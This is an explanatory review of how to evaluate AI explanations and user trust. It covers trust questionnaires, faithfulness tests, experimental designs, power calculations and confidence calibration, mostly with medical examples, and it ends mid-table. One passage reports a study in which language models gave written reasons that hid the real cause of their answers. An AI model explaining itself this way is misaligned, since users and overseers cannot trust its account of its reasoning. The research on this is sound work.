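Holzinger, Carrington and Müller published the System Causability Scale in 2020 with medicine in mind. Users rate their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 5, including that they understood the explanations in the context of their work, needed no help with them and found no inconsistencies between them. The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50, so it ranges from 0.2 to 1, and a user who gives the neutral answer to every statement scores 0.6.

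People often think they understand something when they don't. In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write down how the devices worked. Chromik and colleagues found the same pattern with AI explanations in 2021. Users without technical training rated their understanding lower after the researchers tested it.

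Researchers can test understanding by having users predict what the AI will answer in new cases. A prediction is correct if it matches the AI's answer, even if the AI is wrong. In the pneumonia example, the doctors' own first answers matched the AI's on 64 of the 100 scans. A doctor who knew nothing about the model could therefore predict its answers 64% of the time by giving her own diagnosis, so researchers need a comparison group that sees no explanations. Hase and Bansal used tests of this kind in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) and found that users' ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

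Software can measure the length and reading level of a text without any users. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, for example, estimates the American school grade needed to read it:

$$\text{Grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Readability grades are a poor measure of whether people understand an explanation. "The scan shows a cloudy patch in the left lung" has 10 words and 11 syllables, which gives a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 1.3, roughly the level of a six-year-old. Few children that age could say what the patch implies about pneumonia. The grade also stays the same if "left" is changed to "right", which would make the explanation false. Length is no better a measure, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

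### Clear explanations that misdescribe the model

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually led the model to its answer. An explanation that attributes a pneumonia diagnosis to a cloudy patch on the X-ray is unfaithful if the model was responding to a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays. A model could learn to rely on that label if the hospital treated many of the pneumonia patients in the training data. Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that models could identify which hospital a chest X-ray came from, and that pneumonia detectors often did worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

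A doctor might rate this explanation as perfectly clear, correctly recall which lung it mentioned, and read it in three seconds, but still be wrong about how the model works. To test faithfulness, researchers can cover the patch and run the model again. If the diagnosis and confidence stay the same, the patch probably wasn't the reason for the diagnosis. If covering the label changes them, the model probably relied on the label.

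Similar tests work for language models. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but they gave other reasons for the choice in their written explanations.

Prediction tests can expose some unfaithful explanations. A doctor who believes the explanation about the patch will wrongly predict that the AI will find no pneumonia on a clear scan with the hospital's label. Asking her what the explanation said would not reveal the problem.

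Faithful explanations can also be unclear. A complete list of a model's calculations would be faithful, but no doctor could use it. A faithful explanation may be most useful when the model's reasons are bad, because a doctor who learns that a diagnosis depends on a printed label knows to ignore the diagnosis.

### Do trust questionnaires predict reliance?

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that clinicians reported less trust in some AI advice than in a standard clinical score, but agreed with the AI more often. The 121 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely. Each first judged four cases with the Modified Centor Score, which estimates the probability of strep throat from age and symptoms. They then judged four others with a mock-up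 of an AI that gave a positive or negative diagnosis from a photograph of the throat.

The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to one of three versions of the AI, which showed its accuracy figures, the features that had influenced it, or similar cases. They measured trust as the average rating of three statements on a 7-point scale.

| Advice | Trust | Agreement with advice | Patients without strep referred for a test |
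|---|---|---|---|
| Centor Score | 4.95 | 42% | 30% |
| AI with accuracy figures | 4.65 | 69% | 45% |
| AI with influential features | 4.62 | 63% | 51% |
| AI with similar cases | 4.82 | 76% | 40% |

Clinicians trusted the AI significantly less than the Centor Score when it showed accuracy figures or influential features, but not when it showed similar cases. They agreed significantly more with all three versions of the AI than with the Centor Score. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the AI influenced clinicians who consciously believed they did not trust it.

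The agreement figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The Centor Score gave a probability of only 11–17% for patients who had strep and 5–10% for those who didn't, yet the researchers counted a positive diagnosis as agreement with the higher range. A clinician who saw a 15% probability and diagnosed no strep was using the score sensibly, but the researchers recorded this as disagreement.

Most of the difference between the Centor Score and the AI came from patients with strep, whom clinicians diagnosed correctly 10% of the time with the Centor Score and about 60% of the time with the AI. In patients without strep, clinicians agreed with the Centor Score 75% of the time and with the three versions of the AI 77%, 65% and 90% of the time. Only the 90% figure was significantly higher than the Centor Score's. The AI was always right, the Centor cases always came first, and clinicians did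 not record a diagnosis before they saw the advice, so some of the agreement may reflect their own judgment.

Other behaviour fitted the trust ratings better. Clinicians ordered significantly more tests for patients without strep when they used the two versions of the AI that they trusted significantly less than the Centor Score. Among the three AI versions, those with higher trust ratings also had more agreement and fewer of these tests. The differences in trust between the AI versions were small enough to be due to chance, but the pattern suggests that a questionnaire may work better for comparing versions of one system than for comparing a new AI with a familiar tool. Gomez and colleagues suggest that clinicians trusted the Centor Score partly because they knew it well and professional bodies endorse it.

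Other studies disagree about how closely reported trust matches behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one that found a strong relationship and others that found large gaps, which one group of researchers named the "trust reliance paradox". In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with conversational AI, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and the effect was small. A questionnaire that covers both the AI's competence and its good intentions may therefore predict behaviour less well than a few questions about competence.

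The correlation between trust and following an AI's advice can reverse depending on how researchers group the data. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 across all participants, but correlations from −0.17 to −0.35 within the groups that saw different explanations or none. This can happen if the groups with higher average trust also follow the AI more, while within each group the more trusting people follow it less. Researchers therefore can't use the overall correlation to predict which members of a group will rely on the AI most.

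Raees and Papangelis say that trust measures do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. This makes sense for a single score about the whole system, which might predict how often a doctor accepts advice but not which advice she accepts.

### What questionnaires can show that behaviour can't

Hospitals often have to decide whether to introduce an AI before they can measure how clinicians use it. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians in intensive and emergency care, of whom 35 had never used AI in their clinical work. 75% said they would trust AI recommendations for stable patients, compared with 44% for critically ill ones. In interviews, 10 of 11 clinicians preferred alerts that let them opt in to a recommendation. The researchers suggest starting with lower-risk patients, where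 clinicians are most willing to use AI. The clinicians were responding to hypothetical situations, so their answers can help a hospital decide where to begin but can't show whether their trust would be justified.

*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) found a correlation of 0.44 between trust scores and how often people reported using generative AI. People may misremember their own use, so *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* recommends combining questionnaires with records of behaviour.

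Those records leave out people's reasons and, as *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out, their attitudes. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied heavily on AI even though they distrusted it because of its made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They used it largely for social reasons, and social barriers kept them from turning to human experts they trusted more. A university that saw only how often its students used AI might warn them about AI mistakes they already knew about, when making teachers easier to approach would do more good.

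## How should a test with and without explanations be designed?

Researchers can test what explanations change by giving them to a random selection of people and comparing their decisions with everyone else's. Ratings and records of behaviour cannot show this, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without the explanations. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether explanations help its doctors judge an AI's pneumonia diagnoses, and whether they still help if the screen also shows the AI's confidence.

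### Five groups

The hospital varies the explanation and the confidence score separately, which gives four groups of doctors: advice only, advice with confidence, advice with an explanation, and advice with both. A fifth group works without the AI. All five read the same scans.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Advice only and no AI | Does the AI's advice change decisions at all? |
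| Explanation and advice only | What does an explanation do on its own? |
| Confidence and advice only | What does a confidence score do on its own? |
| Both and confidence | What does an explanation add for doctors who already see the score? |
| Both and no AI | Is the complete system better than none? |

If explanations raise accuracy by six percentage points without the score and by one point with it, the two features provide mostly the same help, and the hospital may need only one. A simpler test comparing "both" with "advice only" would show an improvement but not which feature caused it.

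A group without AI is useful for checking whether the advice changes decisions at all, even though it doesn't help measure the effect of explanations. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Without the group that got no advice, the researchers could not have ruled out that both advisers had changed donations by the same amount.

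### What happens in each case

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical sequence. Participants read a profile of a person, make a yes-or-no prediction and rate their confidence in it. They then see the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and have to pick out the features the explanation mentioned. Finally, they make their prediction and rate their confidence again.

The first confidence rating helps explain why people reject advice. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that people whose confidence poorly matched their accuracy also relied on an AI less appropriately. When the researchers helped participants calibrate their self-confidence, participants rejected correct advice less often but accepted wrong advice just as often.

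The doctors without AI should also answer twice, because some people correct themselves when they look at a scan again. If only the groups with AI answered twice, those corrections would look like an effect of the AI.

Requiring participants to prove that they have read the explanation ensures that the test measures the effect of reading it. But busy doctors may skip explanations at work, so the effect there could be smaller.

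Asking participants to decide before they see the AI's output can change the result even more. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others only after recording their own. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their answers. They also found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

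*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern when laypeople judged whether defendants were guilty. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more if they saw it before making their own judgment.

The hospital still needs first decisions to see which answers the advice changed, but it can check for this effect by randomly assigning some doctors in each AI group to see the advice immediately. If explanations change final decisions by about the same amount whether or not doctors decide before seeing the advice, asking for a first decision probably hasn't distorted the comparison.

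### Randomising doctors or scans

The hospital can assign each doctor to work with or without explanations for the whole test, or show every doctor explanations on a random selection of scans. Randomising scans lets the hospital compare each doctor's decisions with and without explanations, so differences in skill between doctors matter less and the test needs fewer doctors. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials that compared decisions with and without an algorithm's help. Researchers randomised individual decision-makers in 189 of these trials, with a median of about 100 decision-makers per trial, and randomised decisions in 52, with a median of 28.

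Randomising which scans come with explanations has a weakness, because what a doctor sees on one scan can affect what she does on the next. If an explanation reveals that the AI relies on a hospital's printed label, she may distrust its unexplained diagnoses as well. This makes the two conditions look more alike, so the test underestimates the effect of explanations. If she instead takes a missing explanation as a warning, the test overestimates the effect.

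In a Wisconsin trial, a judge saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, object that people like to decide consistently, so a judge who gets a score for half of her cases may largely ignore it, even though she would have used a score that was always there. The researchers who ran the trial found no significant sign that earlier cases affected later ones. Raji and Liu reply that the researchers' check could not have detected this problem, because it reshuffled the order of the cases without changing the share that had a score.

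A model by Wang and Baiocchi shows how large the error could be. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and long experience of its advice makes doctors 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong. If doctors in a long trial see the advice on a random half of the scans, they get half the experience and their agreement rises by only 10 points. Each extra point of agreement with this AI adds 0.6 points of accuracy, so the trial underestimates the benefit by 6 points.

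Randomising doctors avoids this error but can introduce another, because doctors in different groups may work together. One who sees explanations may tell colleagues who don't which mistakes the AI tends to make. Randomising whole departments or hospitals reduces this problem, but the test then needs many of them. Only 11 of the 274 trials randomised groups of decision-makers.

Even if doctors never talk to each other, the effect of explanations may change as they get used to them. Only 51 of the trials examined whether effects changed with repeated use or lasted after the help ended. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always have the algorithm's help, some never do, some start partway through and some lose it partway through. If the hospital used this design for explanations, it could compare doctors seeing their first explanation with those who have seen hundreds. It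 could also test whether doctors who lose the explanations do worse than those who never had them.

Randomising decision-makers instead of individual decisions requires a large sample. In simulations of growing automation bias, it had a smaller total error only above about 175 decision-makers when past exposure had a strong effect, and above about 3,700 when the effect was weak. In a small study, randomising scans can therefore give a more accurate estimate despite its bias. For the hospital's test, randomising doctors is safer if the hospital can recruit enough of them, because doctors can't forget what explanations have taught them about the AI when they read the next scan.

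### Separating more following from better choices

Each doctor should see both right and wrong advice, so that researchers can tell whether explanations make her follow all advice more or help her choose. For yes-or-no diagnoses, they can analyse the cases in which her first answer differed from the AI's with a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,(\text{correct}) + c\,(\text{explanation}) + d\,(\text{correct} \times \text{explanation}) + u_{\text{user}} + v_{\text{case}}$$

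Here $p$ is the probability that she switches to the AI's answer, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds of switching. "Correct" is 1 if the advice is right and 0 if wrong, and "explanation" is 1 if she sees an explanation and 0 if not. For wrong advice, both terms containing "correct" are zero, so $c$ is the effect of explanations on following wrong advice. For right advice the effect is $c + d$, so $d$ is the gain in discrimination.

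In the earlier example of 100 scans, doctors without explanations switched to right advice 50% of the time and to wrong advice 25% of the time. With explanations, both rates were 75%. Ignoring the user and case effects, this gives:

| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | −1.10 | Without explanations, the odds of following wrong advice are 1 to 3 |
| $b$ | 1.10 | Without explanations, the odds are three times as high for right advice |
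| $c$ | 2.20 | Explanations multiply the odds of following wrong advice by nine |
| $d$ | −1.10 | Explanations remove the whole advantage of right advice |

A positive $c$ with a $d$ of zero would mean that explanations made doctors more willing to follow the AI but no better at choosing when to do so. A hospital wants explanations with a positive $d$ and a zero or negative $c$.

Researchers should also report percentages, because the two scales can give different results. Suppose explanations raise the rate of following wrong advice from 5% to 10% and the rate of following right advice from 50% to 68%. The gap between the rates grows from 45 points to 58, but $d$ is almost zero because the odds roughly double in both cases.

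The user effect $u$ accounts for doctors who tend to follow any advice, and the case effect $v$ accounts for scans on which the advice is unusually persuasive. Without these effects, the analysis would treat 50 decisions by one doctor as if 50 different doctors had made them, and the result would look more certain than it is.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used a model of this kind. Their 192 participants answered eight medical questions with help from a language model that was right on four and wrong on four. One group saw highlighting on the words the language model was least sure of. They agreed with 89% of right answers and 57% of wrong ones, compared with 83% and 52% in the group without highlighting. Overall agreement was significantly higher with highlighting, but the effect of correctness on agreement did not differ significantly between groups,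 so highlighting did not clearly help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants gave no first answer, so the study could measure only agreement, not whether they switched answers. With only four wrong answers, one unusual question could have had a large influence on the result.

### Testing whether clarity persuades

Researchers can extend the model with the AI's confidence in each diagnosis and the doctor's rating of how clear its explanation is. The confidence is recorded even for doctors who did not see it. If doctors follow advice with clearer explanations more often when correctness and confidence are the same, clarity seems to sway them without indicating whether the advice is right.

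Rated clarity is weak evidence that clear explanations lead users to accept advice. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia may find an explanation clear because it agrees with her. Some scans are also easier both to explain and to judge, so clear explanations and accepted advice may go together even if neither causes the other.

A better design uses two versions of each explanation and randomly assigns one to each doctor. For example, one version might be "The cloudy patch at the bottom of the left lung suggests pneumonia" and the other "Pneumonia is what the cloudy patch at the left lung's bottom suggests". Both have 12 words and give the same reason, but the second is harder to read. The lengths should match because Steyvers and colleagues found that making explanations longer was enough to raise trust.

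The hospital should first check that people understand the clear version better by asking them about its content. It can then replace "explanation" in the model with "clear version". Clarity persuades doctors if they follow the advice more often with the clear version whether the advice is right or wrong, but helps them judge if they do so only when the advice is right.

### How many decisions the test needs

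Suppose doctors without explanations follow wrong advice 30% of the time, and the hospital wants to be able to detect a rise to 40%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance (called the power of the test) of detecting the rise if it is real. The standard formula for comparing two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, with average $\bar{p}$, is:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

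This gives about 356 decisions per group. But a decision is informative only if the AI is wrong and the doctor was initially right, because only then can wrong advice overturn a right answer. If doctors are initially right in 40% of the cases the AI gets wrong, the number of scans needed depends heavily on how often the AI errs.

| AI's error rate | Share of cases that are informative | Cases needed per group |
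|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 8,900 |
| 20% | 8% | 4,450 |
| 50% | 20% | 1,780 |

These figures hold only if decisions are independent, but decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike. To allow for this, researchers multiply the required number of informative decisions by $1 + (m - 1) \times \text{ICC}$, where $m$ is the number of informative decisions per doctor. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between doctors. Villavicencio and colleagues assumed an ICC of 0.20 when planning their study.

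If half the advice is wrong and each doctor reads 20 scans, she makes about four informative decisions. The multiplier is 1.6, so each group needs 570 informative decisions, or 143 doctors. If each doctor reads 100 scans instead, the multiplier is 4.8 and each group needs 86 doctors, which is only 40% fewer for five times as much work per doctor.

These numbers are enough to detect a change in how often doctors follow wrong advice. A change of the same size in discrimination, $d$, is harder to detect because $d$ also depends on how precisely the test measures the response to right advice. If the test has equal numbers of informative decisions about right and wrong advice, it needs roughly twice as many of each.

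### The price of adding errors

Including more wrong advice cuts the test to a fifth of its size in this example, but doctors then work with a much less accurate AI than the one they will use. This distorts the results in two ways, and researchers can fully correct only the first.

The first distortion is in final accuracy. Suppose explanations make doctors 10 percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. Before seeing the AI's answer, doctors are wrong in 35% of the cases the AI gets right, and right in 40% of the cases it gets wrong.

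| Per 1,000 cases | Half the advice wrong | 10% of the advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers gained | 17.5 | 31.5 |
| Right answers lost | 20 | 4 |
| Net change | −2.5 | +27.5 |

The test would show that explanations slightly reduced accuracy, although the same behaviour would improve accuracy with the real AI. Researchers can correct this by measuring responses to right and wrong advice separately, then weighting them by how often each kind of advice occurs in practice.

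The second distortion is that doctors who notice that the AI is often wrong may follow it less, or read its explanations more critically, than they would at work. Raji and Liu simulated judges who trust a system less the more mistakes they see it make, and the measured effect of the system's advice shrank as its accuracy fell. This result follows from their assumption about the judges, but the assumption is plausible wherever people find out about mistakes. Weighting cannot correct for this change in behavior, because nobody in the test worked with an AI that was right 90% of the time.

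Telling doctors that the AI is 90% accurate would not solve the problem either, because it would be false during the test and some doctors would notice. A better check is to give a separate group of doctors a realistic share of errors. This group will see too few errors to estimate precisely how often doctors follow wrong advice, but their rate of following right advice can be compared with the rate in the main test. If it is much higher, the added errors have probably made doctors in the main test suspicious.

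Researchers also have to decide where the AI's errors come from. Fogliato and colleagues chose more of the X-rays on which expert radiologists had disagreed, which made the task harder and the AI's effects easier to detect. Choosing real AI mistakes in this way keeps them believable. Reversing some of the AI's correct diagnoses is easier, but produces mistakes the real system might never make.

### Incentives, feedback and order

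Paid participants lose nothing when they make a wrong decision, such as missing pneumonia, so many studies add a bonus for good decisions. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with an AI's help. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus, 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results, 5 described how the bonus was explained to participants, and 8 did not mention pay. Among the studies that deliberately varied payments, one found that rewards affected over-reliance, while another found that the amount at stake did not affect trust.

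If the hospital pays only for final answers, doctors may give careless first answers, and the AI will appear to have corrected mistakes that doctors would not normally make. The hospital can instead choose one answer at random from all the first and final answers and pay if it is right, which gives doctors a reason to take both seriously.

Bonuses for probability ratings need more care. Suppose a doctor thinks the AI has a 70% chance of being right. If her bonus shrinks in proportion to the distance between her rating and the outcome, she will earn most on average by answering 100%. If it shrinks with the square of the distance, as in the Brier score, her best answer is 70%. Kaur and colleagues found studies that paid participants this way, including one that checked whether they understood the rule.

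Telling doctors after each scan whether the AI was right would teach them how accurate it is. The test would then measure both how well they learn and how they respond to explanations. Jones and colleagues found that such feedback made people much better at telling an accurate assistant from an inaccurate one. The hospital should therefore give every group only the feedback that doctors would get at work, where they may never learn the outcome.

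The order of the cases matters because an early mistake can make people sceptical of later advice. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, each person judged three defendants, and the AI was wrong only about the last one. The error came last for everyone, so the comparison between seeing advice before and after judging is fair, but the results only show how people respond to a mistake by an AI that has just been right twice. Shuffling the cases separately for each doctor prevents the results from depending on one order.

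The hospital should also preregister the test by publishing the main measures, the sample size and the rules for excluding participants before collecting data. Otherwise researchers could try many measures and report only the one that showed an effect. If explanations had no effect, ten independent measures tested at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. The main measures could be $c$ and $d$.

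Exclusion rules can remove enough participants to affect the results. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded 83 of the 275 people they recruited for failing screening or attention checks. If only the groups with explanations have to answer questions about them, those groups will lose more of their careless members, and the groups will no longer be comparable. All participants should take the same check, preferably before the researchers assign them to groups.

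### Do the results apply to doctors and real AI?

Most tests of this kind have studied people who do not make such decisions for a living. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices or crowd workers, and 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one. The samples were fairly large, with an average of about 309 participants. Wang and Baiocchi found that 75% of the trials in their broader review took place in a laboratory or used made-up cases.

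Random assignment ensures that a difference between groups in such a study comes from the explanations, apart from chance, but doctors might respond differently from the study's participants. A novice who reads that a cloudy patch suggests pneumonia has little basis for doubting it, while a radiologist can look at the patch and decide that it is a shadow. Explanations might therefore help experts tell correct advice from incorrect advice, but only make novices more likely to accept advice of either kind. Experts may also ignore explanations out of habit.

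Researchers disagree about how much participants' expertise matters. Agudo and colleagues justify using laypeople by citing earlier work in which laypeople and professionals responded similarly to algorithms in criminal justice. Fogliato and colleagues argue that experts have ingrained ways of making decisions and may treat AI differently. Fogliato's arrest-prediction experiment found no sign that seeing the algorithm's prediction first drew laypeople towards it, whereas the radiologists agreed with the AI more when they saw its findings first. The tasks also differed, so the contrast doesn't prove that expertise was the cause, but it is a reason not to assume that results from one group apply to the other.

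A simulated AI lets researchers control exactly when it is wrong, but its mistakes may be too easy to spot. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, participants read seven testimonies that all pointed to guilt or all to innocence, and the simulated AI's one mistake was to conclude the opposite. A real AI is more likely to fail on a hard case, such as a blurred scan that also confuses the doctor. People may therefore reject a simulated AI's mistakes more often than a real system's.

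Recording a real AI's answers in advance avoids much of this problem and still lets every participant see the same advice. Villavicencio and colleagues did this with a language model and kept its overconfident mistakes. The hospital could do the same with past scans, using its own doctors and the actual errors and explanations of the AI it plans to buy.

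## Does showing a confidence score bring reliance into line with accuracy?

When people can see an AI's confidence score, they usually follow its high-confidence advice more often and its low-confidence advice less often. This brings their reliance closer to the AI's accuracy only if its high-confidence advice is right more often than its low-confidence advice. Showing the score improves their decisions only if they can do better than the AI on low-confidence cases.

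### An early test with income predictions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports two often-cited experiments. In the first, 72 people predicted, with help from an AI, whether a person's income was above a certain level. The researchers divided them into eight groups of nine and showed the AI's confidence to some groups.

Participants who saw the score switched to the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was higher. According to a summary by Fregosi and colleagues, they tended to trust predictions with scores above 80% and to doubt those below 60%. But showing the score did not make their final predictions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a confidence score can help people calibrate their trust but does not by itself guarantee better decisions.

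The second experiment added a group of nine people who saw a Shapley explanation, which divides a prediction into contributions from each fact about the person being assessed, such as age or education. The explanation had no noticeable effect on trust calibration. But comparing two groups of nine gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.4 times the standard deviation between individuals, which is very large. The result is weak evidence that explanations have no effect, and larger experiments have tested them since.

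### Confidence that matches or contradicts the answer

Fregosi and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change theirs. The AI was right on 10 of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved about 26%.

The researchers called the AI's confidence calibrated on the eight puzzles where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated on the seven where it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. On the other five, its confidence was medium. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

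Calibration compares confidence with the share of right answers in a group, so a single answer can't be calibrated. If an AI gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 80 of them are right, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but this study's definition would count the 20 wrong answers as miscalibrated. The experiment compares a set of puzzles on which the label was a perfect guide to whether the AI was right (an AUC of 1) with a set on which it was exactly backwards (an AUC of 0). Real confidence scores fall in between, so a hospital should not expect an 18-point difference from recalibrating its AI.

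The comparison would also be unfair if more of the advice on the "calibrated" puzzles was correct. Only correct advice could help participants, no matter how the AI labelled it, and it could help a great deal because most of them were probably wrong at first. Fregosi and colleagues do not state how many puzzles in each set came with correct advice. The accuracy gains and bias ratios they report depend slightly on these numbers, and fit a design in which the AI was right on four of the eight "calibrated" puzzles and four of the seven others. If that was the design, the amount of correct advice doesn't explain the difference.

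A simpler explanation is that people followed the AI when it sounded sure. The reported automation bias is 0.14 for both calibrated and low-confidence advice, and 0.46 for both miscalibrated and high-confidence advice. The figures match because automation bias concerns only wrong advice, and wrong advice is "calibrated" exactly when its confidence is low. The bias figures therefore can't show whether participants noticed the miscalibration, although Fregosi and colleagues suggest that they may have.

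Participants' ratings of the advice's usefulness also depended more on how sure the AI sounded than on whether the advice was "calibrated". On a four-point scale, ratings averaged 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low-confidence advice, but 2.21 for "calibrated" advice and 2.09 for "miscalibrated" advice.

Everyone saw the same puzzles, with the same advice and labels, in the same order, so a few unusually hard or easy puzzles could have affected the results. Recruiting more people would not have fixed this. The study had no group that saw the advice without a label, so it shows that a misleading label is worse than an accurate one, but not whether an accurate label is better than none.

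### AI that is too sure or not sure enough

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) changed the confidence score by a more realistic amount in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. Their participants identified photos as New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then with an AI's answer and confidence score. People working alone were right about 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42 people, but its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

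Participants practised on 10 photos, answered questions about their trust, and then judged 30 more photos. In the first experiment, nobody told them whether the AI's scores were accurate or which of its answers were right. In the second, which had 126 participants, the researchers said before the practice whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also told participants after each practice photo whether their answer was correct, and reported the AI's overall accuracy when the practice ended.

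| AI's average confidence | Told about calibration | Adoption rate | Misuse rate (wrong advice followed) | Disuse rate (right advice rejected) | Gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| 70% | No | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| 80% | No | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |
| 70% | Yes | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |

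When participants knew nothing about the calibration, the overconfident AI led them to follow more wrong advice, and the underconfident one led them to reject more right advice. Participants' accuracy was around 5 points lower with either of these than with the calibrated AI. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one described its confidence correctly, and most participants thought it was about right. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three AIs, even though adoption ranged from 40% to 70%.

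Telling people about the miscalibration made most of them aware of it but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Users of the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often. Adoption fell to 46%, compared with 59% for the calibrated AI, although both were right equally often. In principle, participants could have subtracted 10 points from each score and used the AI as well as anyone else. Average trust in the overconfident AI's predictions was 4.4, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment.

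The reaction to the underconfident AI is harder to justify. Its users learned that it was more accurate than its confidence scores indicated, which should have encouraged them to follow it. But their adoption rate hardly changed, and their trust in its predictions was lower than in the first experiment, at 4.4 instead of 5.0. Li and colleagues suggest that people apply social rules to computers, treating overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill. The warning also left out the size of the error, which may have mattered. Its example of an overconfident AI showed 90% confidence but was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the one participants faced.

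The researchers assigned the three AIs at random but ran the two experiments separately, so comparisons between the AIs are more reliable than comparisons between people who knew about the calibration and people who didn't. Neither experiment had a group that saw advice without a score.

### Calibrated scores that do not change decisions

Correcting a model's scores may also make little difference to what people do. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), participants saw a model's estimate of the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Others judged whether to approve loans. The researchers recalibrated the rain model's scores to match how often it had rained, which cut its ECE from 0.089 to 0.008. Recalibration alone did not bring people's decisions closer to the model's predictions.

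Nizri and colleagues blame the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory of choice, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the study's formula and settings, a stated 90% feels like 79%, and a stated 10% like 17%. The researchers therefore made the calibrated scores more extreme, so that an 80% chance of rain appeared as 90% or slightly more. People's decisions followed the predictions more closely with these scores than with any other version, though their trust ratings did not differ between versions.

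Decisions that match predictions more closely aren't necessarily better. Someone planning a wedding may sensibly move it indoors at a 30% chance of rain, even though it will probably stay dry. The adjusted scores are also no longer calibrated, so anyone who takes "90%" literally will be misled.

Vodrahalli and colleagues had already reported in 2022 that exaggerating an AI's confidence could improve people's accuracy. This is plausible where people give good advice too little weight, as they did on average in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. In the city experiment, however, the overconfident AI helped people less than the calibrated one. Fregosi and colleagues warn that exaggeration could increase automation bias when people can't tell that the AI is wrong.

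### Learning to correct a misleading score

People may learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they find out often enough whether the AI was right. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people in *Learning to Trust*. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's guess at the most common colour and its confidence in that guess. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

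The AI was right half the time. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an AI whose confidence scores were centred correctly, too high, too low or reversed. With reversed scores, the AI was more likely to be wrong when its score was high.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred correctly | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
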